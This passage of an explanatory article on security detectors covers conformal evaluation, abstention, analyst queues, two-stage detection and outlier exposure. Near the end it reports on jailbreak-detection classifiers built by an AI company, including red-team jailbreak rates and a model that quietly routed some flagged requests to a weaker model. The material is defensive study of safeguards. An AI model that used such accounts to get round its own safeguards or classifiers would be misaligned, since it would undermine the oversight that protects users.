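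The developer then computes this score for a calibration set of labelled items. Suppose ten benign flows had 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 30% of trees disagreeing, and the forest labels a new flow benign with 10% of trees disagreeing. The new flow's p-value is the share of the ten whose score is at least as high. Two are (12% and 30%), so the p-value is 0.2.

An item's credibility is the p-value for the label the classifier chose. Its confidence is 1 minus the largest p-value among the other labels, which is different from the classifier's own probability. If the classifier labels a flow "benign" and the p-value for "malicious" is 0.05, the confidence is 0.95. If confidence is high but credibility is low, "benign" fits the flow better than "malicious" but neither fits well, which ordinary softmax probabilities can't show.

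Each label has its own credibility threshold. If the threshold for benign is 0.25, the detector rejects the new flow and passes it to an analyst. To choose the thresholds, Barbero and colleagues tried random combinations on the calibration set. Among those that rejected fewer than 15% of items, they kept the one with the highest F1 score on the accepted items.

Among items with the same label, more disagreement never raises the p-value, so a credibility threshold has the same effect as a threshold on the underlying score, set separately for each label from past items. The detector can therefore still accept a confident miss. If only 1% of trees disagree with the benign label for the new malware, eight of the ten benign flows have at least that much disagreement, so the malware's credibility is 0.8 and the detector accepts the label.

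### Four years of Android apps

Jordaney and colleagues tested Transcend by joining two collections of apps from different sources, which made the change in the data abrupt and easy to notice. Barbero and colleagues instead took 259,235 Android apps from a single source, dated 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. They trained a linear classifier on the 2014 apps and tested it month by month on the next four years.

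The original method retrains the classifier once for every training app, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time. Transcendent offers three versions that need less computation. One leaves out a tenth of the training apps at a time and pools the scores, which took 46 hours. Another sets aside a single calibration set, which took 11.5 hours. The third has ten models each judge the app against their own calibration set, and accepts a label if more than half of the models accept it.

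The table gives the F1 score averaged over the 48 months.

| | Pooled tenths | Single calibration set | Ten models voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Accepted apps, using credibility | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Accepted apps, using credibility and confidence | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Rejected apps, using credibility | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Accepted apps, using the classifier's probabilities | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

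Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. With credibility thresholds, the two simpler versions kept F1 on the accepted apps above 0.8 for two years. Thresholds on the classifier's probabilities helped much less, raising F1 only from 0.46 to 0.53 with pooled tenths.

The size of that gap is puzzling because a probability that rises steadily with distance from the boundary ranks apps in the same order as the distance does. Separate probability thresholds for each label could therefore have rejected the same apps. The difference may come from the search for thresholds or from how the researchers fitted the probabilities, which gave worse results even before any rejection. The probabilities did much better in a separate test on PDF files, whose features hardly changed over the test period.

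The zero in the fourth row proves that the classifier would have mislabelled every rejected malicious app. Barbero and colleagues take it as proof for all rejected apps, but F1 ignores benign apps that a classifier labels correctly, so the detector could have rejected any number of them and still scored zero. It rejected about 26 apps a day, or some 38,600 over four years, and the whole collection contains only 26,387 malicious apps. At least 12,000 of the rejected apps were therefore benign, though the classifier might have mislabelled some of those as well.

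An earlier study by Miller and colleagues estimated that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so 26 would be manageable. But those 26 were about a fifth of the incoming apps, more than the 15% the researchers had aimed for, because the rejection rate rose each year as the malware changed. On the example network, a fifth of the traffic would be 200,000 flows a day. The researchers also tried the opposite goal of rejecting as little as possible while keeping F1 on the calibration set at 0.8 or more. The rejection rate then stayed below 10%, but the quality of the accepted labels declined over time.

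### Packed Windows programs

In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025) tested conformal evaluation on a harsher change. They combined a LightGBM model with ten neural networks, trained this detector on the Windows programs in EMBER2018, and tested it on packed programs, whose code is compressed or scrambled until the program runs. Malware authors pack programs to evade detection, and some legitimate companies do it to protect their software.

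The detector labelled 72% of the files correctly. It missed only 1% of the malware but called 84% of the benign files malicious, so nearly all of its 87,881 mistakes were false alarms. When the researchers used the detector's probability as the nonconformity score, as Barbero and colleagues had done for Windows files, it accepted 22.8% of these mistakes and withheld the rest. When they instead used the uncertainty of the ten networks, measured by entropy, the share of mistakes it accepted fell to 16%.

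Both scores led the detector to withhold many correct predictions. With the probability score, it withheld about half of its 223,833 correct predictions along with the mistakes, leaving 58% of all the files unlabelled. With the entropy of the networks' average prediction as the score, it withheld about two thirds of the benign files it had labelled correctly, compared with roughly 45% with the probability score. The researchers suggest several destinations for withheld files, including analysts and a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a program and records what it does. Most of a queue of about 180,000 files would have to go to automated tools rather than analysts.

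The new score did worse on both counts on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020 that is closer to the training data. The detector was still 99% accurate on these files.

| Test files | Score | Mistakes accepted | Correct predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018 | Probability | 7% | 11% |
| EMBER2018 | Ensemble uncertainty | 18% | 18% |
| BODMAS | Probability | 2% | 24% |
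| BODMAS | Ensemble uncertainty | 3% | 33–34% |

A company can't know in advance which kind of files it will face, so the 16% is a weak reason to switch to the new score.

Part of the cost comes from how the threshold was chosen. Yumlembam and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the harmonic mean of the percentage of correct predictions accepted and the percentage of mistakes rejected. On the EMBER2018 test files, one percentage point is 15 mistakes or 3,085 correct predictions, so when the two percentages are similar, the method will withhold roughly 200 correct predictions to stop one more mistake. At 0.2 a review, those 200 cost 40, four times the cost of a missed attack in the example. Chow's rule would have stopped withholding predictions much earlier.

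### A guarantee that the right label is included

Conformal evaluation does not guarantee how often the accepted labels are right. Conformal prediction, the older theory behind it, provides a guarantee about a set of labels rather than a single label. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) applied conformal prediction to language models fine-tuned to classify network flows from a text description of their features.

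The model gives each of five labels a probability, and the nonconformity score of a label is 1 minus that probability. Li computed the score of the true label for 300 calibration flows and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 286th score, because 95% of 301 is 285.95, which rounds up to 286. A new flow's set contains every label that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7 and the model gives a flow 55% for benign, 35% for scanning and less than 10% for each of the others, the set is "benign or scanning". A flow goes to an analyst unless its set contains exactly one label.

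The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 95% of the time. If the new flow comes from the same source as the 300 calibration flows, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 286 is 286/301, just over 95%. This holds for any model, however bad, and for any kind of data.

The assumption, called exchangeability, is that the order of the calibration flows and the new flow carries no information. New attacks violate it, and so does an attacker who alters traffic to avoid detection. Li tested this by randomly changing features that an attacker controls, such as packet counts and durations. On three benchmarks, the share of sets containing the true label fell from the 95% target to 85%, 39% and 9%.

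Calibrating on traffic altered in the same way brought coverage back to between 95% and 97%. On CIC-IDS-2018, though, the sets then contained more than four of the five possible labels on average, so the detector reached the promised coverage by ruling out very little. The true label was the model's top choice for only about a third of the altered flows, and a new cut-off can't change that. Against an attacker who could adapt to the model's outputs, coverage fell again, to between 76% and 88%. Li restored it on one benchmark by giving the model only features that an attacker can't influence, which lowered accuracy on normal traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

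Barbero and colleagues had the same problem with their Android apps. An earlier method that used conformal prediction to decide when to abstain made predictions of about the same quality on the apps it accepted and the apps it rejected, which they attributed to the failure of exchangeability. Conformal evaluation tries to detect this failure by treating low credibility as a sign that the data have changed.

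Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee offers little protection where attacks are rare, because it applies only to coverage averaged over all flows. In the example network, 99.998% of flows are benign, so a detector that returned the set "benign" for every flow would meet a 95% or even a 99.9% coverage target without detecting any attacks. Li found a milder version of this problem, where coverage was as low as 48% for one rare type of attack while overall coverage stayed near 95%.

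Using a separate cut-off for each type of traffic solves the problem in principle, and it raised that worst case from 48% to 98%. But a 95% target requires at least 19 labelled examples of each type, because with fewer, the rank used to set the cut-off doesn't exist. The example network takes almost a whole day to produce 19 attack flows, and a new type of attack has no labelled examples.

### When the queue is full

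Chow's rule assigns every review the same cost and doesn't limit the number of reviews. A team that can handle only 80 cases a day has to choose among them, and the best choice depends on what an alert does. If the malicious label blocks traffic, a review saves the most where blocking and allowing have equal expected costs, which is at a probability of about 9% with the costs from the first example. The team can select its cases by raising the review cost in the rule until only 80 a day fall within the review band. At a review cost of 0.5 the band narrows to between 5% and 50%, and at 0.8 to between 8% and 20%. If an alert only starts a review, the team should review the most suspicious flows first.

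If analysts receive even slightly more cases than they can review, the backlog keeps growing. With 100 cases a day and room for 80, the backlog after 30 days is 600 cases, or more than a week's work. A review a week late does little to stop an intruder who starts scanning other machines within minutes, as the one at the Illinois centre did.

An attacker can also overload the queue on purpose by making large amounts of harmless activity look unfamiliar, and a real attack may then wait behind those cases. The company therefore has to decide beforehand what happens to cases that nobody reviews. If the system passes them as benign, an attacker can get through by filling the queue, and if it blocks them, an outsider can disrupt ordinary work. The company can reduce both problems by limiting the number of cases from one source and grouping similar cases into one.

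A sudden rise in abstentions should trigger its own alert. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising abstention rate as a sign that the classifier is out of date. Li cautions that a high rate may mean only that the cut-off is too loose for ordinary traffic. To tell these cases apart, a team needs to know how often the detector abstains on a normal day.

### When analysts miss attacks too

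The band from 2% to 80% assumes that analysts are always right. In the field experiment by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts recognised real threats in 79% of their decisions, so they missed 21%. If the example company's analysts do the same, and never mistake a harmless flow for an attack, a review costs

0.2 + 0.21 × 10p = 0.2 + 2.1p

Review is now the best choice only when the probability of an attack is between 2.5% and 26%. The lower limit has hardly changed, but the upper limit has fallen from 80% because sending a probable attack to an analyst who may dismiss it is riskier than blocking it.

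Analysts could do worse if they see the detector's most likely label first. Many systems can display it beside the case even when the detector abstains, and for a doubtful flow on a network with few attacks it will nearly always be "benign". Suppose seeing it triples the share of attacks that analysts miss, to 63%. The band of attack probabilities where review costs least then shrinks to between 5% and 11%. If analysts always agree with the label, a review costs 0.2 + 10p, which is more than the benign label costs at every probability, and the company would save money by closing the queue.

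None of the experiments by Barbero, Yumlembam or Li and their colleagues included analysts. All three groups compared the detector's output with known labels, which assumes a perfect reviewer. A company can measure its own reviewers by adding known attacks to the queue and counting how many they find with and without the detector's label displayed. The test cases need to be rare, since analysts who expect many real attacks may look harder than those who have not seen one all week.

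## Reducing false alarms without missing more attacks

Changing the alert threshold moves a detector along its ROC curve, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce one without increasing the other, the company has to improve how the detector ranks flows.

With the ten invented flows, catching all four attacks required a threshold of 0.005, which also flagged the backup and the accounting program's update. Suppose the developers add a feature that measures how regularly a program sends packets, and the malware's score rises from 0.01 to 0.40. A threshold of 0.20 then catches all four attacks, and the backup is the only false alarm.

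A lower false-positive rate (FPR) doesn't by itself show a better tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks. *How Far Should We Need to Go* reports that adding a filter to one detector cut its FPR from about 25% to about 10%. The paper describes removing false positives while still detecting attacks as a promising direction for research, so the filter may have caused the detector to miss some attacks it had caught before.

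### Two-stage detection

In two-stage detection, one detector screens all the traffic and another examines only the flows the first one flags. Suppose the first stage on the example network catches 95% of attack flows at an FPR of 1%. It passes on 19 attack flows and about 10,000 benign ones. If the second stage has a 95% detection rate and an FPR of 0.1% on those flows, it raises about 18 real alerts and 10 false ones. Precision is 64%, compared with 1.9% if the second detector examined all the traffic by itself.

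According to *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of penetration testing with language models, the combined detection rate is the product of the two stages' detection rates, and the combined FPR is the product of their FPRs, if the stages make independent errors. Here the detection rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, and the FPR is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.001%, the rate Axelsson thought necessary.

The company now misses about one more attack flow a day than with the second detector alone. It can avoid most of these extra misses by lowering the threshold of the first stage, whose false alarms take up computing time rather than analysts' time. If the first stage then catches 99.5% of attack flows at an FPR of 10%, the second stage examines 100,000 flows and raises about 100 false alerts. The combined detection rate is 94.5%.

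All of this assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. Both can flag a nightly backup or a newly installed program, and then the first stage passes on the flows that the second is most likely to misclassify. The next table shows what happens to the 1,000 false alarms that the second detector would raise if it ran on all traffic, provided the two stages still catch 18 attack flows.

| Share of the 1,000 that the first stage also flags | False alerts a day | Precision |
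|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 64% |
| 10% | 100 | 15% |
| 50% | 500 | 3.5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.8% |

In the last row, the first stage saves computing time but removes no false alarms. A company therefore has to measure the second stage's FPR on flows that the first stage flagged, not on ordinary traffic. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently prompted copies of one language model tend to fail on the same inputs. It recommends a second stage that uses another provider's model, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule.

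A second stage cannot catch an attack that the first stage has discarded. The new malware scored 0.01, so it would probably never reach the second stage.

### What two-stage systems have achieved

A second stage can remove more real findings than false alarms. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked the findings of a scanner that probes websites for weaknesses. The scanner flagged 91 of 200 test cases on two practice websites. The published percentages imply that 70 of these were real weaknesses and 21 were harmless. With the best prompt, the language model removed 10 of the 21 false alarms but also 16 of the 70 real findings.

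The model did worse when it judged groups of findings. The scanner's reports combine the 91 cases into about 30 alerts, and a verdict on an alert applies to every case in it, so removing a false alarm can also remove real findings. When it judged whole alerts, the model removed nine false alarms and kept 45 real findings, compared with 54 real findings when it judged each case separately with the best prompt.

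*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) reports a clearer but smaller gain. On logs of web attacks, a two-stage system missed 131 attacks and a single model missed 143, with 12 false alarms each. The two-stage system therefore improved the curve, at least at that point.

Analysts can also serve as the second stage. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which analysts recognise 90% of attacks. When they review all alerts instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls from 97% to 89%.

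Some systems use the second stage to find attacks that the first one missed. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) ran Suricata, a signature tool with about 52,700 rules, on five days of the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark and gave the flows it didn't flag to a small neural network. Since either stage can raise an alert, the second stage adds false alarms as well as detections. On the original recordings, Suricata recognised between 0.2% and 2.2% of each day's attack flows, so the network had to find nearly all of them.

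On the day with the fewest attacks, 2,216 among 458,483 flows, the combined system caught an estimated 98% of attacks with a precision of 55%, assuming its components make independent errors. That is an FPR of about 0.4%, or 4,000 false alarms a day on the example network. The neural network had trained on the same families of attack it was tested on. When Santillana trained it only on earlier days, its detection rate on the last day, which contained mostly floods and port scans, fell from 99.6% to 34%.

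The best evidence from real use comes from the related task of detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that the AI company Anthropic built for this task. A classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which examined about 10% of the traffic in one version.

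That two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than a single strong classifier, partly because of other engineering changes, but testers found serious jailbreaks at about the same rate (0.009 per thousand attempts).

The final version's first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal values. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that each of the two classifiers picks up signals the other misses. Over a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the original. On the example network, that would reduce false alarms from 3,800 a day to 500.

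Detection also seems to have improved. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. No one knows how many real jailbreaks either system missed in live traffic.

### Separate baselines for each kind of event

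A single threshold treats a score of 0.6 the same way on every machine. If a backup server's harmless flows score 0.6 every night and an office laptop's rarely exceed 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 raises false alarms on the server and misses unusual activity on the laptop. Comparing each score with the normal scores for the same machine or kind of event can improve the ROC curve, because it changes how flows from different sources rank against each other.

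*Not All Relations Are Equal* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to records of activity inside computers. Its system, RECAL, builds a graph whose nodes are programs, files and network connections. Each link has a type, called a relation, such as "read", "write" or "execute". In one dataset, the most common relation occurred about 140,000 times as often as the rarest.

RECAL trains a neural network on benign activity to reconstruct hidden information about each node. The network does this separately for each relation, and training gives common and rare relations equal weight. A large reconstruction error suggests unusual behaviour, but some relations have large errors even for benign activity. RECAL therefore compares each error only with benign errors for the same relation and converts it to a p-value, much as conformal evaluation does.

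It then combines a node's p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over the relations and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution. Suppose a program's "write" error has a p-value of 5% and its "execute" error has a p-value of 2%. If the errors were independent, a combination at least this unusual would occur about 0.8% of the time. Errors for the same node are probably not independent, so Zheng and colleagues treat the result as approximate.

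They tested RECAL on three DARPA datasets of simulated attacks, then removed or replaced parts of it. The table gives the F1 score and false positive rate (FPR) as percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Version | CADETS: F1 | FPR | THEIA: F1 | FPR | TRACE: F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.99 | 0.0004 | 99.93 | 0.0041 | 99.99 | 0.0019 |
| No calibration per relation | 96.05 | 0.3581 | 99.44 | 0.0838 | 99.51 | 0.0128 |
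| No balanced training or calibration | 99.26 | 0.0569 | 99.94 | 0.0043 | 99.44 | 0.0513 |
| Mean and variance instead of p-values | 97.09 | 0.2261 | 99.50 | 0.0741 | 99.86 | 0.0311 |
| Average over relations instead of Fisher's method | 98.67 | 0.0958 | 95.49 | 0.7652 | 99.57 | 0.0714 |

Removing only calibration raised the FPR on all three datasets, by about 900-fold on CADETS. But the version without calibration or balanced training did better than this on THEIA and CADETS, and as well as the full system on THEIA. The benefit of calibration therefore depends on the dataset and on the rest of the design.

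The FPRs are probably optimistic, because Zheng and colleagues chose each dataset's threshold to give the highest F1 on the test data. They didn't test RECAL on a working network. *How Far Should We Need to Go* reports that detectors of this general type had an FPR of 18.5% on industrial computers and produced 39,830 false alarms.

RECAL also missed the same 18 malicious nodes on THEIA in every run. Seventeen were associated with a single file, and their activity closely resembled benign behaviour. Using a separate baseline for each kind of event can't help detect an attack that looks normal for its kind.

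A separate baseline for each machine requires enough benign data from each one. Verifying an FPR of 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign flows with no false alarms, and a laptop's traffic may change before the laptop produces that many. If an intruder is already active during collection, the baseline will include the intruder's traffic.

### Spending a fixed labelling budget

A detector's ranking also improves when it trains on newer examples, but someone has to label them. The usual approach, called active learning, sends analysts the cases the model is least sure of and retrains the model on their labels.

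McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, combined this approach with abstention in an Android malware detector trained by reinforcement learning. The detector labels each app "benign" or "malicious", or rejects it. A correct label brings a reward and a wrong one a penalty, both ten times as large for malware, and more recent apps count for more. Rejecting an app that the detector would have mislabelled brings a small reward. Rejecting one that it would have labelled correctly brings a penalty ten times as large as the reward for the correct label.

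The researchers tested DRMD on the 2014–2018 apps that Barbero and colleagues had used and on 159,839 newer apps from 2021 to 2023. They trained it on the first year of each collection and tested it month by month on the rest. In one experiment, DRMD could not reject apps, but analysts labelled up to 400 of its least certain cases each month. The table gives the average monthly F1, in per cent, for DRMD and the best of three conventional classifiers under the same labelling limit. All of them used Drebin, a standard set of app features.

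| Apps labelled a month | 2021–2023: DRMD | 2021–2023: best other | 2014–2018: DRMD | 2014–2018: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| 50 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| 100 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| 200 | 75.8 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| 400 | 77.4 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 81.6 |

The labels mattered more than the choice of method. Fifty labels a month raised DRMD's F1 by 11 to 13 points, and the next 350 added only two to five more. With 400 labels a month, a conventional classifier beat DRMD by eight points on the older apps.

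McFadden and colleagues report that, averaged over all settings, DRMD beat the best conventional classifier by 5.2 points without rejection or new labels, by 14.5 when it could reject apps, and by 10.1 when it could reject apps and also received new labels. The standard deviations of these gains were about as large as the averages, at 5.4, 12.9 and 10.8 points. Each setting was run only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

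F1 doesn't reflect the burden of rejecting apps. When DRMD wasn't learning from the apps it rejected, it rejected between 45 and 655 a month, depending on the app collection, the features and the penalty for rejecting. The highest figure is about 15% of a month's apps. A higher penalty usually reduced the number, but when DRMD also learned from the apps it rejected, rejecting fewer could leave it with too few new labels. On the older apps with Drebin features, it rejected only three a month at the highest penalty, and its F1 fell to 53.7.

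McFadden and colleagues don't report false alarms separately, and they didn't test the system in a working company. Analysts who review the least certain cases also wouldn't see a confident miss like the malware. They would mostly label odd but harmless flows, which should reduce future false alarms more than it reduces missed attacks.

### Training on unfamiliar examples

Developers can also train a detector to be unsure about inputs unlike its usual data. In outlier exposure, they collect examples that belong to none of the known classes and add a penalty to the training loss:

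loss = loss on known examples + λ × average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k

Here K is the number of labels, p_k is the probability of label k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the model gives every label the same probability. With two labels, an outlier scored at 99% benign adds a penalty of 2.31λ, while one scored at 50% adds 0.69λ.

If this worked perfectly, new malware would score 0.5 instead of 0.01 and trigger an alert at any threshold below 0.5, but a new accounting program might also score 0.5 and cause a false alarm.

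Santillana tested the method on UNSW-NB15, withholding one of nine attack families at a time. The model abstained if no label reached a probability of 50%. Without outlier exposure, it abstained on an average of 37.5% of flows from the withheld family and labeled 55% as a different attack. When Santillana added training examples of the withheld family as outliers, the abstention rate rose to 87.9% and the share labeled as a different attack fell to 9.2%. The model's F1 on the known families fell by less than one point.

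The gain depended on having examples of the new family. When Santillana replaced those examples with known flows altered by random noise, the model abstained on only 35.4% of the withheld flows, slightly fewer than with no outliers. A company that already has labelled examples of a new attack could instead train the detector to recognise it.

The same limit applies to adding an explicit "unknown" label. Meiri and colleagues trained theirs on traffic from the same dataset as the test flows. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, treats the results of adding such a label as a rough upper bound, because the method assumes that developers know the unfamiliar data in advance. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that examples fully representative of later unknowns are hard to find, so developers usually use a large, varied collection instead.

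*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows what can happen when the unfamiliar inputs a classifier later receives differ from the substitutes used in training. The researchers trained an image classifier on ten categories of photographs, with other natural photographs as outliers. It became better at recognising most kinds of unfamiliar image, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Its accuracy on altered images from the ten familiar categories also fell by more than 10%.

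If detectors behave the same way, outlier exposure could make a new version of a familiar program harder to classify. None of these experiments used live traffic, and only Santillana's involved network attacks.

### Responses between allowing and blocking

Offering more responses leaves the ROC curve unchanged but makes some errors cheaper. Suppose again that blocking a harmless flow costs $50, a review costs $10 and a missed attack flow costs $5,000. The company adds a cheaper response, asking the user to log in again, which costs $1 of a legitimate user's time and stops 80% of attacks. For a flow with probability p of being an attack, the cheapest response is now:

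| Probability of attack | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025% | Allow |
| 0.025% to 0.9% | Ask for a new login |
| 0.9% to 80% | Send to an analyst |
| Above 80% | Block |

The login request raises the threshold for review from 0.2% to 0.9%. With a calibrated detector, at most 10,000 flows a day could reach 0.2% and at most about 2,200 could reach 0.9%, so the analysts' maximum workload falls by more than three quarters. However, up to 80,000 flows a day could trigger a login request, and many flows come from background programs with no user to ask.

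Santillana's VX-One, designed for the edge of a network, has several such responses. Its neural network estimates the probability of an attack, its type, and its severity on a four-level scale. Separate rules then raise an alert, drop the traffic if the attack is probably severe, mark scanning as low urgency, or abstain if no attack type is likely enough. *VPID* (2026) describes a simpler design with two thresholds that divide a risk score into three levels of response.

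VX-One never multiplies its probabilities together, because they may not be independent. If two outputs each give a 50% probability for the same event, the chance that both are true is 50%, not 25%. The system also takes about a millisecond per flow, fast enough to act before most of the traffic has passed.

Santillana's thresholds didn't transfer between networks. Abstaining below 50% confidence rejected 3% to 92% of flows from withheld attack families on UNSW-NB15, but almost none on CIC-IDS2017, where the model was nearly certain even about unfamiliar attacks. For days with few attacks, Santillana recommends using the model's output as advice instead of dropping traffic automatically. The tests used only public benchmarks and measured classification, not the harm each response would prevent or cause.

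In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model with a graded response. When its classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, and they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Fortune (2026) reported that the response to flagged requests about AI development was at first invisible to users, and that Anthropic made it visible after criticism. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related switches to Opus 4.8 by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests,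 but it gives no detection rates, so some of the reduction may have come from a looser boundary instead of a better classifier.
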